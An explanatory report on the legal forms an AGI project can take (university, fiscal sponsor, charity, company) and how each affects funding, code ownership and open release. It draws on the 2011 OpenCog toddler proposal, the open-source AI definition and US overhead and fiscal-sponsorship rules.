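# Nonprofit, university or company: legal forms for AGI projects and their effect on open-source release

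## The legal forms an AGI project can take, and what open release means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, or more. Groups that set out to build it have worked inside universities, charities and companies, and a few have put a company under a charity's control. The legal form determines who can dismiss the project's leaders, whether investors can buy a stake, who owns the code, and who decides whether outsiders may have it. Many groups also promise open release, which means publishing their software or models for anyone to use. The legal form they chose at the start partly determines how easily they can afford to keep that promise and how easily a later board can drop it.

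*OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a 2011 draft funding proposal by Ben Goertzel and Gino Yu, lays out most of the legal options on a single page. They sought US$3 million over four years, enough for about 15 staff, to build software with the general intelligence of a three- or four-year-old child. Goertzel had founded OpenCog, an open-source software project aimed at AGI, and Yu was his co-investigator at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The draft is document EFTA01114145 in the files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The U.S. Department of Justice reported the release of those files to Congress in *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026).

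The simplest nonprofit route was a grant to the university, but overhead, the university's charge for buildings and administration, would have raised the cost. Goertzel and Yu preferred to work in the university's technology incubator, which also took outside projects, while a separate charity held the money and passed it on every few months. The candidates for this role were the OpenCog Foundation and Humanity+, a US charity, and Goertzel held board-level roles in both. For a commercial project, they could use Goertzel's consulting company, Novamente LLC, or another existing company, or they could start a new one to sell game AI, toy robots or service robots. The code was to be open source in every case.

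Goertzel and Yu expected the choice of legal form to make little difference to daily work, since almost everything from the executive director down would stay the same. They proposed a management board above the director, made up of themselves and at least one person appointed by the donors. It would meet twice a year and approve senior hires. But such a board has only the authority that the legal holder of the money allows it. Depending on the legal form, a university, a charity's directors or a company's owners could overrule it.

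### Ownership, control and surplus

A nonprofit may earn money but may not pay its surplus to owners. "Charity" here means a nonprofit with tax-exempt charitable status, which in the United States usually falls under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. A project without that status can use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages tax-deductible donations on the project's behalf, usually for a fee. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The table shows the usual US position; contracts and other countries' laws change the details.

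| Form | Who owns it | Who appoints the board | Who may receive the surplus | Where the assets go if it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University project | The university; the project is not a separate legal body | The university's own rules decide who governs it; the project has no legal board | No private owner; unspent money stays with the university or returns to the funder | The university keeps the equipment; its rules and the grant terms decide who holds the code |
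| Project under a fiscal sponsor | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor's own rules decide; any project committee is subordinate | No private owner; the sponsor reserves the money for the project's purpose | The sponsor, or another charity with a similar purpose |
| Charity of its own | Nobody | Often the sitting directors, who choose their successors; sometimes voting members | Nobody; it goes back into the work | Another charity or a public body |
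| Company | Its shareholders | The shareholders | The shareholders | The shareholders, once creditors have their money |
| Public benefit corporation | Its shareholders | The shareholders, unless the charter gives someone else seats to fill | The shareholders, subject to the directors' duty to weigh the public purpose | The shareholders, once creditors have their money |
| Charity that controls a company | The charity holds the controlling votes; investors may hold other shares | The charity's directors choose the company's directors, or most of them | The company's shareholders; the charity must keep its part for its purpose | The company's shareholders, after creditors; the charity's part stays charitable |

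The last column matters because if founders could close a charity and keep what was left, they could let the surplus build up for ten years and then pay themselves all at once.

An organisation can fit more than one row. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) uses "enterprise foundation" for a nonprofit that owns and controls a for-profit business, and groups the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture maker IKEA with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is also a benefit corporation. Its founders set it up as a company with a public purpose and then gave a trust control over it.

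### Why a bar on paying out profit can earn trust

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published the standard explanation of why anyone would choose to have no owners. A donor who pays a relief organisation to feed people in a distant country never sees the food. If the organisation had owners who could keep unspent money, they would gain by feeding fewer people, and the donor would have trouble catching them. Hansmann called this problem "contract failure", because an ordinary contract gives little protection to a payer who cannot judge what the seller delivered. A nonprofit is under a "nondistribution constraint", which bars it from paying surplus to the people who control it. Its managers can still waste money, but they cannot take as profit what they save by delivering less.

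Hansmann applied the same reasoning to paying customers. A patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals, and parents struggle to judge a college. A donor to an open AGI project is more like a donor to a relief charity, because the money pays for research meant to benefit strangers years later. Few donors could judge whether the attempt is serious or hopeless.

Scholars dispute how much reassurance the bar gives. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that Hansmann had conflated donors with customers and that contract failure explains only the organisations that serve donors. On that view, the argument still holds for a project funded by gifts. An article in the *American Business Law Journal*, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), goes further and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to comparing a nonprofit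 manager's gain from cheating with a company manager's, because the smaller gain may still be large enough to tempt someone. The bar also blocks only one way of taking money out of a charity, since it does not by itself stop the charity from overpaying its staff or making bad purchases from a director's own company.

A second drawback of the nonprofit form is that it has no shareholders to vote out directors or inspect the books, so managers could run the organisation for their own benefit. Hwang and Lund argue that a shared purpose can partly replace shareholder control by keeping managers and employees working toward the same goal. They also think contract failure explains too little, because nonprofits own breweries and sweet makers, whose products any customer can judge. Their evidence that these businesses do better is partly anecdotal, as they acknowledge, and a list of famous survivors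 leaves out the nonprofit businesses that failed.

The ban on paying out surplus reassures donors, but it also prevents a nonprofit from selling shares, because a share is a claim on part of that surplus, usually with a vote for directors. A nonprofit can charge customers, borrow and ask for grants, but it cannot raise money by offering investors part of its future profits. This limit was tolerable for 15 people in a Hong Kong incubator, but it becomes serious when a project needs more computing power than donors will pay for.

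### Open weights, open source and fully open models

Ordinary software is open source when its author publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. OpenCog's code fits this definition, but the definition is harder to apply to today's leading AI models. Programmers write the code that trains such a model, but its behaviour comes from its weights (or parameters), the very large set of numbers that training produces. A developer can publish the code without the weights, or the weights without the code.

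A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's service. Open weights means anyone can download the trained parameters, though the data, code or licence may be restricted. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, objects to calling this open source because users can run the model or train it further but cannot see how its makers produced it or change it from the ground up. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data.

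The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It asks for more than open weights and somewhat less than full openness. The four freedoms carry over from software: to use the system for any purpose without permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make these freedoms real, the developer must supply three things:

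- the parameters, on terms that the Initiative approves;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information describes the training data but need not include all of it. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that the law lets them share. They must say where to get both public data that others can inspect and data that others can obtain or buy. They may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail.

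The permission to keep training data secret drew the sharpest criticism. Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that such a definition makes no sense, because training data is how a neural network gets programmed and is therefore its source code. The Open Source Initiative replied that developers do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The two sides have different users in mind. People who want to adapt a finished model can often manage without the original data, but those who want to check what went into it or rebuild it from scratch need that data.

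While the Initiative was drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Five passed: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and T5 from Google. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. An open licence was not enough to pass. In *Open source AI is a lie, but it doesn't have to be*, jacobhaimes notes that Mistral released its weights under Apache 2.0, a recognised open-source licence, but did not release everything else that went into its models. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute are nonprofits and all four failures came from companies, but this is only weak evidence that legal form matters, because the sample is tiny and Google is also a company. The Initiative also warns that the results are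 not certifications.

The distinction also reveals a gap in the OpenCog pledge. Goertzel and Yu promised that all the *software* would be open source, but this does not clearly cover the contents of the Atomspace, the knowledge store that would have held much of what their AI toddler learned from experience. The gap was a small point in 2011, but it matters more for a modern model because the learned part is most of what people want.

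### A count of AGI projects in 2020

The fullest attempt to count AGI projects by legal form and openness is now six years old. For *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched publications, company databases and code repositories on behalf of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and found 72 active projects. Of these, 33 had some code online and 5 gave it out on request. They found no code for the other 34. Four projects had two institutional homes, so each appears in two rows of the table.

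| Type of institution | Projects | With some open code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 39 | 14 | 36% |
| Academic institution | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Government | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| No institution | 7 | 5 | 71% |

Academic projects were about twice as likely as private companies to publish code. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that companies withheld theirs for commercial reasons. Companies still supplied more open projects than any other group because there were more of them. One of the six nonprofits released nothing. A project counted as open if it had any AGI-related code online, so one that published a single tool counted the same as one that published everything.

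The survey also found a shift towards companies. Counted by the same methods, 32 of the projects active in 2017 were in private companies and 21 in academic institutions, compared with 39 and 15 in 2020. The survey attributes the academic decline mainly to project leaders who moved on or retired. Two projects, OpenAI and SingularityNET, were already part nonprofit and part private company. Goertzel led SingularityNET.

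This count is now dated. It relied on public information, found mainly through searches in English, and left out deep-learning groups that did not openly aim at AGI, a boundary that would be hard to draw now. There seems to be no later count of the same kind. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, with data to June 2026, sorts notable systems by where their authors work, so it omits projects that have produced none. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5.6 million open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but presumably very few of them aim to build AGI.

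### The case against choosing a nonprofit by default

Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit*, written for founders of AI safety projects, disputes the common assumption that people with charitable aims need a charity. Manifund is itself a nonprofit, a funding platform whose income comes mostly from a 5 per cent fee on donations. It argues that companies also do good, but get paid only for *excludable* goods, which a seller can withhold from people who do not pay. A founder should therefore ask who benefits from the work and whether any of them can pay.

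Manifund sees large advantages in forming a company if a project can earn revenue. A company can sell shares, reinvest its revenue and offer employees a stake. It also finds out sooner if its product is useless, because customers stop paying within days, while a donor may take 3 to 12 months to decide on the next grant. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, both began as nonprofits and spun off companies to grow.

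The tax deduction favours charities. A donor who pays tax at 37 per cent can give a charity 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.59 times, as much as they could give a company at the same after-tax cost. Manifund reckons that a company's extra 10 per cent chance of growing tenfold is worth far more, but the difference is smaller than that suggests. If the organisation would otherwise stay the same size, such a chance raises its expected size by 0.1 × 9, or 90 per cent, against 59 per cent for the deduction. The charity comes out ahead if the chance is below about 6.5 per cent, and nobody knows the figure for a particular project. Size is also a poor measure here, since a company can grow tenfold without giving away anything more.

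On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who works for the grantmaker Longview agreed that founders should consider companies but thought the piece played down the drawbacks of companies. The commenter added that a coming wave of donations could make this an unusually good time to start an ambitious nonprofit. The piece's primary author, who posts as Carol, doubted that more money would speed up grants and suspected that grantmakers hold back for fear of funding bad projects. A commenter from Manifund replied that some funders each wait for the other to pay first, which had delayed Manifund's own projects by weeks or months.

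For work that is given away, the argument depends on whether the developer can exclude people who don't pay. Once a developer publishes code or weights under an open licence, anyone can copy them, so the developer can no longer charge for access to them. Manifund concedes that research for publication, the closest case to open release, is a textbook public good that suits a nonprofit. A company can still release its work openly if it sells something else that it can withhold. Goertzel and Yu had this in mind for their toy robots and service robots, where the buyer would pay for the machine and the code inside would be free. OpenCog itself began as company code, which Novamente wrote between 2001 and 2008 and then opened.

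Such a company always has a reason to withhold whichever part its customers would pay most for. A charity with no product to sell does not have that incentive, but it has to ask its donors for more money when its grant runs out, which for the toddler project would have been after four years.

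## University hosting: overhead, ownership and control

A university can host an AGI project without anyone founding a new organisation, because it already has offices, a payroll, lawyers and students. Goertzel and Yu's only stated objection to this route was the overhead, but they gave no rate. US overhead rules did not apply in Hong Kong, but they are public and detailed, so they can provide an illustrative estimate of what a university would cost a project of that size.

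### From award to final report

A research grant normally goes to the university, not to the researcher who wrote the proposal. That researcher becomes the principal investigator (PI), who leads and is responsible for the work, but a central office negotiates the terms and signs the agreement. The office then opens an account for the project, and the PI spends from it by sending requests to other departments.

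To hire a programmer, the principal investigator (PI) writes a job description. The personnel department fits it to a pay scale, advertises the post and issues the contract. To buy a server, the PI goes through the purchasing department, which may want competing quotes and a security check. The university adds overhead to each eligible expense. On many federal grants, it pays the bills and then claims the money back from the agency. The PI reports on the research, usually once a year, while the finance office reports on the spending, and auditors may later examine the accounts.

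These procedures protect the funder, but their main effect on a small software team is delay. If a hire takes four months, a four-year project loses a twelfth of that person's time, and overhead rates don't include this loss.

### How US universities calculate overhead

Direct costs are those that a university can tie to one project, such as a programmer's salary. Overhead covers what many projects share, and US universities also call it indirect costs or facilities and administrative (F&A) costs. The formula is short:

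overhead = rate × modified total direct costs (MTDC)

"Modified" means that some direct costs do not count. As the University of Minnesota's *Modified Total Direct Cost Base & Exclusions* explains, the university adds up all the direct costs and then subtracts the exclusions. What remains is the base. In Stanford University's *Modified Total Direct Cost (MTDC)* (2020), the base consists of salaries and benefits, materials, supplies, services, travel and the first $25,000 of each subaward, which is money that the university passes to another organisation to do part of the research. A 2024 revision of the federal rules raised that limit to $50,000 for newer awards. The base leaves out:

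- equipment and other capital spending;
- rent;
- tuition, scholarships and fellowships;
- patient care and payments to support participants, such as trainees at a workshop;
- the rest of each subaward.

Most of these are large sums that take little work to administer, because the paperwork for a server does not grow in proportion to its price.

Zhang (2026), in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*, gives the example of a 50 per cent overhead rate, under which a university receives up to 50 cents on top of each eligible dollar. Overhead is then at most a third of the whole grant, rather than half.

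Each university negotiates its overhead rate with the federal government, based on its own accounts. Zhang reports that some universities have rates of 60 per cent or higher, and that any university may charge at least 15 per cent. In early 2025, Harvard's rate for research on campus was 69 per cent and MIT's was 59 per cent. Projects in rented space off campus pay less, typically around 26 per cent, because the university does not supply the building.

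Private foundations usually pay far less overhead than the federal government does. Many allow 10 to 15 per cent, and the Gates Foundation has long capped the rate for US universities at 10 per cent. The actual gap is a little smaller than the difference in rates, because some foundations let a project list rent or administrative staff as direct costs, which a federal grant would normally treat as overhead.

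### The toddler project's budget under US rules

Goertzel and Yu's preliminary budget was US$750,000 a year. The table compares it with two versions of the same project hosted by a university that supplies the office, accounting and legal work.

| Yearly cost in US$ | Incubator plan | University at 50% | University at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, pensions and medical cover | 575,000 | 575,000 | 575,000 |
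| Travel | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Computing hardware | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Robots | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Office | 70,000 | in overhead | in overhead |
| Accounting and legal | 10,000 | in overhead | in overhead |
| **Direct costs** | **750,000** | **670,000** | **670,000** |
| Base for overhead (salaries and travel) | none | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Overhead | none | 300,000 | 90,000 |
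| **Total** | **750,000** | **970,000** | **760,000** |

At 50 per cent overhead, the university route costs US$220,000 a year more than the incubator. The US$3 million that Goertzel and Yu wanted would last about three years and one month instead of four years. To stay within US$750,000 a year, they would have to cut about US$147,000 from salaries, or roughly five of the junior developers they planned to pay US$25,000 each. At 60 per cent overhead, the yearly total exceeds US$1 million.

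At 15 per cent, a typical foundation's rate, the university would have cost about as much as the incubator. The two routes cost the same at about 13 per cent. The toddler project was looking for private donors, so the 15 per cent column is more realistic for a project of its kind, if the university will accept that rate.

The base is approximate because it treats all the computing hardware as equipment, while the federal definition now covers only items costing US$10,000 or more. The robots, at about US$15,000 each, would qualify, but the developers' laptops would not. If none of the computing hardware qualified, the total at a 50 per cent overhead rate would rise to US$995,000.

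### What the overhead pays for

The US$300,000 is partly offset by the US$80,000 that the project would no longer spend on its own office, accounting and legal work. Zhang lists equipment and facilities maintenance, IT services and administrative support among the things overhead covers, so a university might also replace the draft budget's system administrator (US$15,000) and administrative assistant (US$10,000). That would reduce the total at 50 per cent overhead to about US$930,000. The project would also gain things not included in its budget, such as a library, insurance, colleagues in other departments and doctoral students who might join.

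Whether this is worth the remaining US$180,000 depends on what the team would use. A university charges most research on its campus the same overhead rate, so 15 programmers with desks and a few servers pay the same percentage as a chemistry group that needs fume hoods and hazardous waste disposal. Software projects probably get less for their overhead than the average project does.

Universities say they lose money on overhead. SRAI's *Hot Issues in Federal Grants Management* (2026), a set of slides from a society of research administrators, argues that universities often pay overhead up front and recover only part of it, while private laboratories work with uncapped rates. Research administrators have an interest in that conclusion. But the federal government has limited the administrative part of a university's rate to 26 percentage points since 1991, so a university that spends more than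 this on administration has to cover the difference from other funds.

### The attempts to cap federal overhead at 15 per cent

In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would pay every institution an overhead rate of 15 per cent, whatever rate it had negotiated. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Defense announced the same cap soon afterwards. These three matter more to AI than NIH does, since they fund much of the computer science research in US universities.

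Courts blocked all four caps. In January 2026 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling against NIH on two grounds. Congress had barred such a cap in the health department's budget laws since 2018, and the cap conflicted with the department's own regulations on overhead, as the law firm Venable explains in *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026). The administration let the 90-day deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass without giving a reason and dropped its appeals in the other three cases, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations.

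Thomas and Scarcella (2026), in *US must pay university group's legal fees in case over Pentagon*, report that the Pentagon case ended with a judge in Boston awarding the Association of American Universities more than $450,000 in legal fees in August. The Defense Department had defended its cap by citing the NIH and Energy caps, even though judges had blocked those too.

Negotiated rates therefore still apply in December 2026, though the administration has kept the 15 per cent cap in its budget request for 2027. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also proposed a rule for all federal grants that would leave the rates alone but have political appointees favour institutions with lower ones when proposals are otherwise equal. According to *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, from NAICU, an association of private colleges,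 the rule would also let agencies end a grant that no longer advances the administration's priorities, and would pay for publication only if the grant required it and the agency had approved it beforehand. The power to end grants would threaten an open AGI project more than the limits on publication payments, because posting code online costs almost nothing, but a team that expects four years of salaries cannot plan around a grant that might stop after one.

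Congress has barred OMB from issuing the rule until 11 December 2026. Quinn (2026) reports in *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule* that the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee and the Senate Democrats both want to extend the ban in the next stopgap funding law. Knott (2026) reports in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* that NSF had planned similar changes, which would have made grants easier to cancel and restricted publication costs, but dropped them in November. Other agencies are still writing parts of the OMB proposal into their policies, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the proposal.

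University and research associations have proposed replacing the current system with the FAIR model, which would account more precisely for what each project uses. FABBS supports the model as more transparent, but OMB objects that it might raise overhead payments to large organisations. A software team might benefit, since it would no longer share the cost of facilities it doesn't use, such as a chemistry building.

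A cap would reduce a university's overhead income but not its running costs. For the toddler project, a drop from 50 to 15 per cent would cost the university US$210,000 a year. It would have to find that money elsewhere, cut services or turn such projects away.

### Who owns the code and who may publish

Under US copyright law, an employer owns what its employees write as part of their jobs. Universities customarily leave articles and books to the professors who wrote them, but many claim software that staff wrote on a grant or with substantial university resources. An invention belongs at first to the inventor, so universities have their staff sign over the rights in advance. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 lets a university keep the patents on inventions that came out of federal grants, while the government receives a free licence to use them. Students who are not on the payroll often own their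 own work. A program written by staff, students and volunteers can therefore have several owners.

A university can own code and still release it openly. The University of California, Berkeley gave away its version of Unix under a licence that names the university's Regents as the copyright holder and lets anyone use the code. Developers still use that licence. The decision belonged to the university, however, and a university's technology-transfer office may first want to check whether it could sell the work. A PI who has promised donors open code needs the university to accept that promise in the grant agreement, before the money arrives. For the toddler project, this would have applied only to new code, because OpenCog's existing code was already public.

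University hosting protects the publication of papers more than the release of code. US universities generally refuse contracts that would let a sponsor forbid publication, though they often give a company a month or two before publication to look for patentable inventions. This is an advantage over working at a company, which can keep any of its employees' results secret. But a university can publish a paper that describes a system in detail without releasing the code or weights.

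### What a principal investigator can decide

Within the approved budget, a principal investigator (PI) chooses the research questions, picks the students, selects job candidates and decides what to publish and when. The PI cannot sign a contract for the university, promise anyone a permanent post, give away the university's code without permission or move large sums between purposes the funder has fixed. If the PI leaves for another university, the grant stays behind unless the university releases it and the funder agrees to the move.

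The university employs the programmers, usually on contracts that end with the grant. A project leader with tenure is hard to dismiss and may have a safer job than the head of a charity or company. Universities also struggle to match what companies pay AI engineers, because their pay scales have to be consistent across departments.

Goertzel and Yu wanted a management board. A university could let this board advise on senior hires, but the university would still issue the contracts itself and might well object to donors choosing its research staff.

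### Access to computing

Goertzel and Yu put computing hardware at less than 10 per cent of their costs, and it is under 7 per cent in their budget table. They wanted laptops, a few servers and one machine built on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now do most AI training. That was reasonable for a system meant to learn from conversation and a robot's experience. For a group that wants to train a large neural network from scratch, computing is the largest cost, and few universities have enough of it.

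Meta reported that training the largest version of its open-weight model Llama 3.1 in 2024 took about 31 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Stanford's Marlowe cluster, shared by researchers across the university, has 248 of these chips. Running nonstop on this task alone, they would take about 14 years to do the same work. Renting the GPU time at an assumed $3 an hour would cost about $93 million. At that price, the toddler project's yearly hardware budget would rent two H100s year-round.

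Overhead charges make renting computing more expensive. Universities normally charge overhead on rented cloud computing, which counts as a service, but not on servers they buy, which count as equipment. At a 50 per cent rate, a group that rents $1 million of computing needs a $1.5 million grant, unless its university has agreed to an exemption. This encourages groups to buy their own machines, which become outdated and need power and cooling that the university has to pay for from its overhead income.

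A principal investigator who wants to train a leading model alone will run out of computing power long before overhead becomes the deciding cost. Much useful research needs far less computing power. A university group can study or adapt a model that someone else has trained and released, and some universities have joined larger partnerships that build open models with donated or public computing.

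### An outside charity that serves university groups

Researchers can also stay at a university and route only part of their funding outside it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity, gives free help to university groups working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI). Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

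BERI takes applications from research groups and pays for things that the groups it accepts would struggle to get through their universities. In a call for applications, it lists equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel, and experts hired to support the research. A principal investigator who needs a programmer for six weeks can get one through BERI without creating a university post. By 2020, BERI had provided just over $1 million of such support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. The total had risen to more than $6 million by the time of the call.

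The money comes from donors who care about the same risks. By July 2022, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had given more than $7 million and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million, some of it for BERI's work with other organisations. Some gifts are for a named group, such as the $30,000 over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended to support Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. Donors can also split a project's funding between the university and BERI. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* records two Open Philanthropy grants totalling $380,800 for one summer fellowship, of which about $245,000 went to the university and the rest to BERI.

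The university can't charge overhead on a donor's gift to BERI because the gift is not a grant to the university. At a 50 per cent overhead rate, $30,000 sent through a university would buy $20,000 of services. Through BERI, the group can use nearly the whole amount, but only because other donors pay for BERI's staff. The university also still provides the offices, the network and often the PI's salary. The arrangement works while it stays small, because the university would have good reason to stop it if most of a department's funding bypassed the university.

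BERI's help also changes who owns the work. A programmer on BERI's payroll is not a university employee, so the university does not automatically own that programmer's code, and BERI could release it without asking the technology-transfer office. If university staff wrote the rest of the program, BERI and the university would have to agree on a licence. The PI is still bound by the university's rules on outside support and conflicts of interest. A charity of this size also cannot solve the computing problem, since all of the $6 million would rent about 2 million H100 hours at $3 each, roughly a fifteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

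Goertzel and Yu's preferred plan took the same idea further by keeping the whole budget outside the university. This would have avoided university overhead, but probably not a fiscal sponsor's fee. The Apereo Foundation, which sponsors academic open-source software, charges 10 per cent, according to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Apereo Foundation*. Their draft also left open whether the charity or the incubator would employ the programmers, which would largely have determined who owned the new code.

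## Fiscal sponsorship: using another charity's legal status

Goertzel and Yu's preferred plan for the toddler project relied on a fiscal sponsor, such as Humanity+, to receive tax-deductible gifts. In a 1993 book, the lawyer Gregory Colvin described six models of fiscal sponsorship, which US practitioners still refer to by the letters he gave them. Models A and C dominate. Of the 376 sponsors in the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts* (May 2024), 174 use Model A and 237 use Model C, including 61 that use both. The 376 sponsors host 20,566 projects.

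### Model A and Model C

In Model A the project becomes part of the sponsor, much as a research group is part of a university. If a donor gives $10,000 to an AI project, the sponsor receives the cheque, sends the donor a receipt, keeps a fee of perhaps $1,000 and records the other $9,000 as money for that project. When the project's leader hires a programmer, the sponsor issues the contract and pays the salary. The leader is legally the sponsor's employee or volunteer, as the law firm Adler & Colvin explains in *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012).

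In Model C the project stays outside the sponsor, as a separate organisation or sometimes a person. The donor's cheque, the receipt and the fee are the same, but the sponsor pays the $9,000 to the project as a grant, often in instalments. The project hires the programmer itself and reports its spending to the sponsor.

A white paper from the City of Chicago lists legal liability and intellectual property among the main differences between the two. The table shows the usual arrangement, which a contract can change.

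| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project |
| Who signs contracts | The sponsor | The project |
| Who owns new code | The sponsor, if its employees wrote it; volunteers keep their copyright unless they sign it over | The project or its contributors |
| Who owns the trademark | The sponsor | The project |
| Who is liable if something goes wrong | The sponsor | The project, though the sponsor answers for its own handling of the money |

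NumFOCUS, a US charity that sponsors scientific software, offers both models. In the first, it takes on all legal responsibility for the project and can register and hold its trademark. NumFOCUS legally owns the project's assets, because a project with no legal existence of its own cannot own anything, although it describes them as belonging to the project rather than to individual contributors. In the second, the project handles its own taxes and liability. NumFOCUS accepts only projects with a standard open-source licence, which would suit an open AGI project. However, it is not considering new applications while it updates its financial systems.

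Some sponsors don't fit neatly into either column. Software in the Public Interest (SPI), which began as a legal home for the Debian operating system, holds money and property for projects without owning or governing them. Most of these projects are informal groups of individuals. SPI warns that a court-ordered payment larger than a project's balance could reduce what is available to the other projects. SPI legally owns any equipment worth over $300 that a project buys with SPI funds, according to its *Services offered to associated projects*.

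### Why the sponsor must be free to refuse

US donors can deduct gifts to charities but not gifts to private individuals. If a sponsor had to hand every dollar to the founder, the donor would in effect be giving to the founder and could not deduct the gift. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of HR 9721* (2026) quotes the requirement that the charity have "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use". A charity with this control may pass the money on to someone else.

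Fiscal sponsorship appears nowhere in the tax code or the Treasury's regulations, as the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) points out. Lawyers rely on older rulings from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. One of them, *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966), concerns a US charity that collects money for a foreign charity's project. Donors may deduct their gifts if the US charity has approved the project as serving its own purposes and keeps control of the money. A US sponsor of a project in Hong Kong would have had to meet the same conditions.

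A sponsor can let donors and founders propose projects. In 1987 a court upheld the charitable status of the National Foundation, whose donors had recommended most of its projects. An IRS manual records that the foundation turned down projects that failed any of five tests, which covered the project's charitable purpose, budget, funding, staff competence and whether the foundation could supervise it. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201712014* (2017) revoked the charitable status of a sponsor that often lacked control over its projects' money and could not show that all of it had gone to charitable uses.

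The requirement is easier to neglect in Model C, because the sponsor may come to treat each grant as a formality. Adler & Colvin's *Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012) warns that donors could then lose their deductions, and that a foundation's grant might not count as having gone to a proper public charity. A project that spends money on non-charitable purposes can also hurt the sponsor's other projects, because a sponsor that failed to oversee it may lose its tax exemption, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025).

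A founder who raised all the money and hired all the staff may therefore have less authority than they think. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Donor Intent* explains that under Model A, the founder may raise funds and run the project only as the sponsor's authorised agent. The sponsor can refuse an expense or replace the founder, subject to the terms of their agreement. This usually makes little difference. SPI judges every request independently but generally carries out those that are lawful, within the project's purpose and covered by its balance.

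The sponsor's position matters more in a dispute. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Single Instagram Post Cost One Nonprofit* describes a dispute over 18 Million Rising, a group the Wellspring foundation had supported for years through the group's sponsor, Allied Media Projects. In January 2025, after objecting to a statement by the group, Wellspring asked Allied Media Projects, the legal recipient, to return a new $250,000 grant.

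Goertzel and Yu planned for a charity to pass on money every few months, which looks most like Model C. Under that model, their planned management board could have governed a separate body and had the power to dismiss the executive director, though the charity could still have withheld the next payment. Under Model A, the board could only have advised the charity.

A bill in Congress may make sponsors more cautious. The Ways and Means Committee approved the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act by 23 votes to 15 in July 2026, according to Rep. Lloyd Smucker's *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through Ways and Means Committee* (2026). The bill would require separate accounts for each project and tax "improper conduit arrangements" at rates starting at 20 per cent and rising to as much as 100 per cent if the sponsor does not correct them. BDO's *Proposed Tax-Exempt Transparency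 Rules Could Reshape Nonprofit Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the bill's passage into law this year as uncertain.

The SPONSOR Act, a Senate bill from February, would make sponsors liable for crimes connected with a sponsorship and for some civil wrongs. *Senator Cruz’s proposed legislation threatens fiscal sponsorship of charitable activities* argues that this would change little for Model A, where the sponsor is already responsible, but a lot for Model C. A sponsor liable for a separate AI group's conduct would probably charge more or turn the group away.

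### What sponsors charge

Almost all sponsors take a percentage of the money a project receives, most commonly 5 to 10 per cent. In the Fiscal Sponsor Directory, 55 sponsors have a top rate of 15 per cent or more, usually for government grants, which can require stricter audits.

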